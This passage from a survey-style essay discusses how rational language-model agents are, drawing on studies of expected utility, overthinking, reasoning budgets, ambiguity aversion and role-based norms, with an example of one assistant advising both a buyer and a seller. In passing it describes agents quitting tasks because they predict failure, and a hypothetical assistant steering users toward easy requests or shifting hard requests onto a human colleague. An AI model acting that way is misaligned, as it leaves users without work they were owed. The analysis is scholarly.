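Tak and colleagues probably ran the broadest comparison of models with and without thinking mode. To test continuity, they had each model choose between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A model passed if it switched exactly once, from the $20 to the lottery. To test independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same.

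Thinking mode raised compliance with the axioms, but the prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model could pass those two tests by getting the arithmetic right, so passing them is only weak evidence that it has coherent preferences of its own.

The gambling tests included no such instruction. They offered a choice between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a lottery whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the lottery once the lottery's average payoff exceeded the certain sum. It also treated stated probabilities at close to face value and showed little sign of weighting losses more heavily than gains. Without thinking, models' choices often barely changed with the average payoff.

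Thinking also made the models more responsive to emotional prompts. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to pretend to be afraid, however good the lottery, and it gambled even on lotteries worth less than the certain sum when told to pretend to be angry. Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by adding a pattern for fear or anger directly to the model's internal activity. This had smaller and less reliable effects, and the model's choices still depended on the payoffs.

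The response to the prompts may not be a fault, since a model that avoids gambles because the user asked it to act afraid is following instructions. The result is more worrying for an agent that reads other people's documents, because a frightened tone in a supplier's email could affect its choices if it responds to that tone as it does to a prompt. The response to the injected emotions is harder to excuse because nobody asked the model to act that way.

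Even with thinking, Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, which is backwards, although the larger Qwen3-8B did not make this error. These tests used small models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Measuring the shortfall

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* measures how far a model's expected utility falls short of that of perfectly rational reasoning, a gap it calls rational value risk. For maths and coding problems, a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and rational reasoning always scores 1. Qwen2.5-72B's shortfall was 0.042 on school maths problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems, where GPT-5.5's was 0.431.

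On these tasks, the shortfall is the error rate. A model that can't solve a competition problem counts as irrational because it is compared with the best possible reasoning, not with the best it could do itself. Bounded optimality would compare it only with programs that could run on the same machine. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is closer to this standard because its benchmark is the model's own ability on smaller tasks.

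The paper also acknowledges that it scores only final answers, so a lucky guess counts the same as a proof, and the time taken to answer doesn't affect the score.

Its results on reasoning length are the most useful for judging effort. On school maths problems, the model Tülu-3-8B had a shortfall of 0.858 with no reasoning, 0.152 with up to 256 tokens and 0.123 with up to 2,048. If a right answer is worth $1, the first 256 tokens are worth about 71 cents and the next 1,792 are worth about 3 cents in total. Raising the limit from 256 tokens to 2,048 would therefore pay only if tokens cost less than about $16 per million, assuming the model used them all. On competition problems, longer reasoning helped the small models much less.

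### When more thinking makes things worse

For an ideal agent, a computation that takes no time or resources never has negative expected value, because the agent can keep its original choice unless the result points to a better one. Language models don't have this guarantee, because everything a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, and it can't simply set a bad line of thought aside.

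*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper with the same title as Guo's thesis, reports that other researchers have found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. One explanation is that each step adds a chance of error. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning reduces accuracy, because hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers.

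Long reasoning can also be a sign of too little persistence. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites one set of results in which wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought. The models may have dropped good ideas too early.

*DyCon* (2026) measures overthinking as the share of reasoning steps that come after the right answer first appears. This probably overstates the waste, because the model has no confirmation at that point that the answer is right. If its confidence is only 70%, a check may well be worth the extra computation. The right answer also appeared at widely different points across problems, so no single cut-off would suit them all.

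Instead of thinking, an agent can often try something and see what happens. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent might plan at length and do little, take several dependent steps at once without waiting for results, or quit because it predicted failure. A language model scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the fix had worked.

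Agents with higher overthinking scores produced fewer successful fixes, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because difficult problems could cause both high scores and failures. Also, an agent that quits early gets a high score by definition, and it usually fails.

OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the problems at high reasoning effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3%, for $800. Compared with a single low-effort run, high effort therefore cost about $123 for each extra percentage point, and the second low-effort run about $63. The models and prices are from early 2025, but for any agent, more reasoning is worth buying only if it helps more than other uses of the same money.

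### Training models to ration their reasoning

De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation as a training reward. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model wrote four chains per question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards. They did this five times. The table compares the results with a standard method, STaR, which keeps any chain that reaches the right answer.

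| Model | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The models shortened their reasoning more on easy questions, meaning those the original model could answer without any reasoning, than on harder ones. The training reward depended on the correct answer, which a deployed model doesn't have, so it has to estimate from the question how much reasoning will help.

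At each step, an agent must decide whether to reason before acting. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should make a new plan only if the expected improvement over its current plan outweighs the extra tokens, delay and erratic behaviour that replanning brings. They had Llama 3.3 70B plan at fixed intervals while it played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and explored a maze-like network. It did best at intermediate intervals. In the network, it doubled back most when it planned before every move.

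Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples with occasional plans, then on the game with a penalty for planning tokens. The main result was the reduction in tokens, since the trained model used 85% fewer than the untrained 70B model and scored about the same (0.387 against 0.379). Without the examples, a model trained on the game with the option to plan did worse than one that never planned.

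Current models are worse at dividing effort between tasks. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with the points for each question shown and a single token budget for the whole exam. A sensible strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token, so a 2-point question that takes 500 tokens should come before a 10-point question that takes 5,000.

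The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and the number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much effort they put into it. When easy questions were worth the most, putting the hard ones first lowered the scores of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, by 16 to 19 points on average. In one set of 10-question exams, the models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had also failed with a far larger budget. That figure may be a little high, because they had only one attempt at each question with the larger budget.

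When 20 questions shared one budget, all seven models did worse than when each question had its own equal share, by an average of 5 points. Some of the gap may be due to distraction, because the models saw one question at a time when the shares were equal. With five questions, they did slightly better with the shared budget. Asking them to plan their budget made the open-weight models spread their effort over more questions, but they still didn't favour the valuable ones.

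A model can therefore be good at deciding how much to think about one question but poor at deciding which question to think about. The second skill may matter more for the invoice agent, because a minute spent on a check worth 1.9 is poorly used if the agent could have spent it on a check worth 5.

### Risk, ambiguity and what users want

Tak and colleagues found that thinking models maximise average payoffs by default. This is right for a company that pays thousands of small invoices, since the gains and losses largely even out, but it can be badly wrong for a person who faces one large gamble.

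Suppose a user with savings of $20,000 can take a coin flip that wins $18,000 or loses $15,000. The average gain is $1,500, so an agent that maximises average payoff will accept. But if the user's utility is the logarithm of their savings, winning adds 0.64 and losing subtracts 1.39, so the user should refuse under expected utility theory. The agent has mistakenly substituted its own indifference to risk for the user's attitude to risk, and more reasoning with the wrong utility function will only lead it to make the same mistake more consistently.

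The same models were far more cautious when they didn't know the odds. Tak and colleagues offered a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix, with the same prize for drawing red. Most models nearly always chose the known urn, showing much stronger ambiguity aversion than people usually do. The Olmo model without thinking mostly chose based on the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

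This preference may be rational. If the agent has no reason to favour either colour, the urns are equally good and it can break the tie as it likes. But if it still prefers the known urn when black wins, it violates Savage's axioms, because it would have to think red and black were each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. A tester should therefore offer the prize on each colour. The tester could also raise the prize on the unknown urn until the agent switches, to measure how much it would give up to avoid unknown odds.

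Users may have good reasons to want some caution. Whoever filled the unknown urn might also be paying the prize, and a seller who withholds a failure rate may have something to hide. Someone who has to justify a decision to a manager may also prefer known odds.

But an agent that always avoids unknown odds never learns what they are. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be 80% or 20% red, each red ball wins $30, and the agent draws twice, replacing the ball each time. Drawing from the known urn both times is worth $30 on average. If the agent starts with the unknown urn and draws red, the chance of drawing red from it again rises to 68%, so the agent should stay. If it draws black, it should switch to the known urn. This plan is worth $32.70 on average. Similarly, an agent that avoided unknown odds when choosing suppliers would keep buying from the familiar one and never find out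 whether a new one was better.

An agent can also ask the user how much risk they are willing to take. Like further computation, asking is useful when the answer could change the agent's choice. In the coin flip, the answer decides whether to accept. If one option is better for every attitude to risk the user might plausibly have, the agent should choose it without asking.

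## Judging an agent by the norms of its role

A user's attitude to risk can fill a gap in an assistant's instructions, but the user's preferences can't settle everything the assistant has to decide. Someone selling a van with a cracked engine block may prefer an advert that doesn't mention the crack. An assistant that writes this advert can still count as rational under expected utility theory, which accepts any coherent goals. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects maximising expected utility as the right standard for people or AI systems. It proposes judging an AI system by norms that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects.

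### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats people's preferences as an adequate summary of their values. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences.

A preference only ranks two options; it doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Suppose two travellers both choose a train over a flight, one to cut emissions and the other out of fear of flying. A seat on an electric plane would appeal only to the first, but an assistant that recorded their choices without their reasons couldn't tell which traveller to offer it to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences.

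A utility function can take emissions and fear as separate inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see considerable merit in this approach, but it still assumes that a person can always trade one value off against another. Their counterexample is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may have a preferential gap between the two, but a utility function would have to rank them or treat them as equally good. An assistant that used the function might then steer the person towards one country before they had made up their mind.

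One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates each option by separate values, weighs those values against one another as far as possible, and then decides, perhaps with some options still unranked. This keeps the person's reasons in the model but provides no rule for choosing between unranked options.

### Coherence within one task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject utility functions altogether. People who are buying groceries or planning a trip can usually trade cost off against quality, or time against comfort, and an assistant can then reasonably maximise a utility function. The trouble starts when one assistant works across many tasks and adds up its rewards:

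U = Σₜ R(sₜ, cₜ)

Here R is the reward for being in state s when the current task is c. If easy requests bring more reward than hard ones, the assistant has a reason to talk the user into making easy requests.

Their solution adapts Thornley's proposal for agents that accept being shut down. The agent compares two possible histories only if the same tasks come up at the same times in both. It therefore tries to do each task well but has no preference about which tasks it gets.

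Such an agent may still care about when it switches tasks. Suppose an assistant has no preference between keeping a request and passing it to a human colleague, so it passes on half of them at random. Of every 100 requests, 90 are easy and 10 are hard, so on average it keeps 45 easy ones and 5 hard ones. If it can commit to a policy, it could instead pass on all 10 hard requests and 40 easy ones. It would still keep 50, but they would all be easy, which it prefers. The gaps in its preferences stop it from seeking more of one task overall, but it can still choose which requests the colleague gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into agents at scale, and that systems confined to narrow tasks may not need them.

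### The good assistant

When people compare two answers to train an assistant, they usually judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would like for themselves. Although this training looks like preference learning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that it already teaches models the norms of a role, which is not how developers describe it.

One proposed standard for general-purpose assistants is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that what a user prefers in one setting carries over to another. It helps with hard choices without claiming to know which career or country is best. It can give a user's values more weight than a passing request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It may also refuse to help a user harm someone else.

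The people affected by each kind of system would negotiate its norms, which is different from adding up their preferences. Most users might enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories, so a simple count of preferences would favour it, but negotiated norms could give copyright holders a veto.

### Which unit has to be consistent

Before testing whether an agent meets the norms of its role, one has to decide what counts as the agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks which entity would have a language model's mental states, if there are any. Existing candidates include the model, the hardware that runs it and the single conversation, and the paper adds two that involve the model's persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online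 shopping cart, which is a single cart even though many machines run it. On Chalmers's view, two conversations with no shared memory involve two agents, which can disagree without either being at fault, like Christensen's husband and wife. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of the agent.

Testers don't have to settle this first if they follow Andrews and test consistency only within a fixed role, for example by asking about grocery shopping in one batch of questions and a retirement portfolio in another.

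The rule is open to abuse, because if every conversation counted as a new role, no agent could contradict itself between conversations. A tester should therefore define the role before seeing any answers, preferably using norms that users know about.

### Specialist roles and budgets

Giving an agent a role might also make it less consistent within that role. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) instructed OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no speciality. Each agent divided a budget of 100 points between two products as their prices varied, in 100 sets of 25 rounds. The table gives the critical cost-efficiency index, which is normally 1 for perfectly consistent purchases, and the violations of GARP, the revealed-preference axiom.

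| Agent | GARP violations | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, first version | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic, second version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

The violation counts show no clear effect of specialisation, since the first basic agent had more violations than the biotechnology expert. But the drop in the index is very large. An agent could score 0.125 by spending everything on product A when A costs eight times as much as B, and everything on B when B costs eight times as much as A.

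Wen attributes the result to specialists putting the goals of their field, such as safety, ahead of economic efficiency. This doesn't explain it, because an agent that always gave safety the same weight would be maximising a single function, and its purchases would satisfy GARP as long as it always wanted more of both products. It is also unclear what safety has to do with products called A and B. The agents may instead have misunderstood the task.

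The comparison figures also conflict. Wen gives GPT's average index in the 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues as 0.873, while Andrews puts it above 0.997. Someone should repeat the experiment before concluding that specialist roles make agents inconsistent. If the result holds up, role-relative standards can't excuse the inconsistency, because each agent kept one role throughout, and an economist in particular should be able to manage a budget.

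### Giving reasons and defending them

An agent can stay consistent within its role and still be unable to explain its actions. Kibble (2017), in *Communication Breakdown?*, draws on the philosophers Robert Brandom and Jürgen Habermas to argue that a rational agent must be able to give reasons for its actions and answer challenges to them. The standard textbook definition of a utility-based agent doesn't include this ability.

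For Brandom, anyone who asserts something commits to defending it if challenged, and others can hold them to what follows from it. If the invoice agent says it paid because it found a matching purchase order, it should be able to produce the order. If it then refuses to pay another invoice with a matching order, it should explain the difference to the user. But doubts sometimes need reasons too, so not every challenge deserves an answer. For example, someone who mentions that it is five o'clock doesn't normally have to prove it.

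Habermas holds that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, that they are sincere, and that saying it is appropriate under the relevant social norms. Kibble suggests extending this to actions, so that a user could challenge an agent's payment as ineffective, unintended or improper. An expected-utility calculation might answer the challenge that the payment was ineffective, but whether it was improper depends on the norms of the agent's role.

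Commitments in Brandom's sense are public, so a tester can compare what a language agent has said with what it does, without deciding whether it has beliefs. But language models are very good at producing plausible reasons, including reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. If an agent cites a purchase order as its reason for paying, a tester can check by removing the order and seeing whether the agent still pays.

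Kibble treats giving reasons as necessary for rationality but perhaps not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is debatable. A program that never paid a forgery but couldn't explain its choices would serve the company well, and it seems odd to call them irrational. However, the program would be harder to correct, and it would fail in any role where people are owed an explanation, such as a doctor's.

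### Vague and conflicting norms

Role norms are often vague, and they can conflict. An assistant should be both honest and kind, but an honest opinion of someone's novel may be unkind. If the assistant makes such trade-offs consistently, it starts to look like an expected-utility maximiser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this within a role, since they deny only that one utility function has to cover every role. But the norm "be honest and kind" doesn't specify how to weigh honesty against kindness, so whoever sets the trade-off still has to do the hard part.

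*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that language models cannot robustly detect conflicts between norms and rationally resolve them. It also argues that this weakness leaves the models open to manipulation, and that recent reasoning models had not fixed it.

People may also fail to agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own system. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible, since countries set speed limits without agreeing on how many minutes of driving time are worth one injury. But a developer relying on hypothetical agreement has to guess what others would accept, and real negotiations can go badly for people with little power. *Position*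 (2026) shares the criticism of preference matching but proposes starting from a non-negotiable set of minimum objective standards, even though these would rule out many preferences that people have. Someone would still have to decide which standards to include.

Another objection is that judging agents by role makes them harder to trust. If an agent behaves very differently in different roles, a user who has seen it patiently tutor a child learns little about how it will negotiate a contract. People accept such differences in lawyers and doctors because their roles are public and some norms, such as not lying to clients, apply in all of them. Language agents can meet the same conditions, but it takes more work because one sentence of instructions can change an agent's role without the user knowing.

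### One assistant for a buyer and a seller

Suppose one assistant advises both the buyer and the seller of a used van, in separate sessions with no shared memory. It helps the buyer get a low price and the seller get a high one. No utility function over prices alone fits both sessions, since the assistant prefers $7,500 to $8,500 in one and $8,500 to $7,500 in the other. This difference doesn't make the assistant irrational, because the single goal "get a good price for the client" covers both sessions, and each client gets what an adviser owes them.

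Differences in the assistant's beliefs about the van are harder to excuse. Suppose both clients show it the same mechanic's report. The van is worth $9,000 to the buyer if the engine is sound and $5,000 if it is about to fail. It is worth $500 less to the seller in either case. If the assistant puts the chance of failure at 20% in both sessions, the van is worth $8,200 to the buyer and $7,700 to the seller, so they can agree on a price. If it tells the buyer 30% and the seller 10%, the van appears to be worth $7,800 to the buyer and $8,100 to the seller, so they cannot agree on a price.

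An adviser's role doesn't justify drawing two different probabilities from the same report. The assistant could reasonably give different probabilities if the seller had also shown it a service history that the buyer didn't have. So its goals can vary with the client, but its credences should be the same when its evidence is the same. This requirement is stricter than Andrews's rule, which wouldn't check for the contradiction if advising buyers and advising sellers counted as separate roles.

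Evaluators have to test confidentiality on the whole system. When one assistant advises both a buyer and a seller, a shared memory might let it look up the seller's lowest acceptable price while advising the buyer. Each conversation could still seem faultless when read alone, even though the seller's confidentiality had been breached. The operator should keep a separate memory for each client and tell both that the assistant also advises the other side.

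Now suppose the seller mentions the cracked engine block and asks for an advert that says "no known faults". Loyalty to the client conflicts with the norm against harming others. Buyers and sellers could probably both accept a rule that the assistant keeps a client's lowest price secret but won't help to hide a defect. The assistant could defend this rule to either side, because buyers have no right to know how little a seller would take, but they rely on adverts being true. It should therefore refuse to write the advert and urge the seller to disclose the crack.

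The rule doesn't cover a case where the seller keeps quiet about the crack but the buyer's session can read the shared memory. If the operator has promised to keep everything sellers say confidential, the assistant can't warn the buyer without breaking that promise, and it can't honestly recommend the van either. Its best option may be to stop advising the buyer, as a lawyer might after discovering that two clients have opposing interests.
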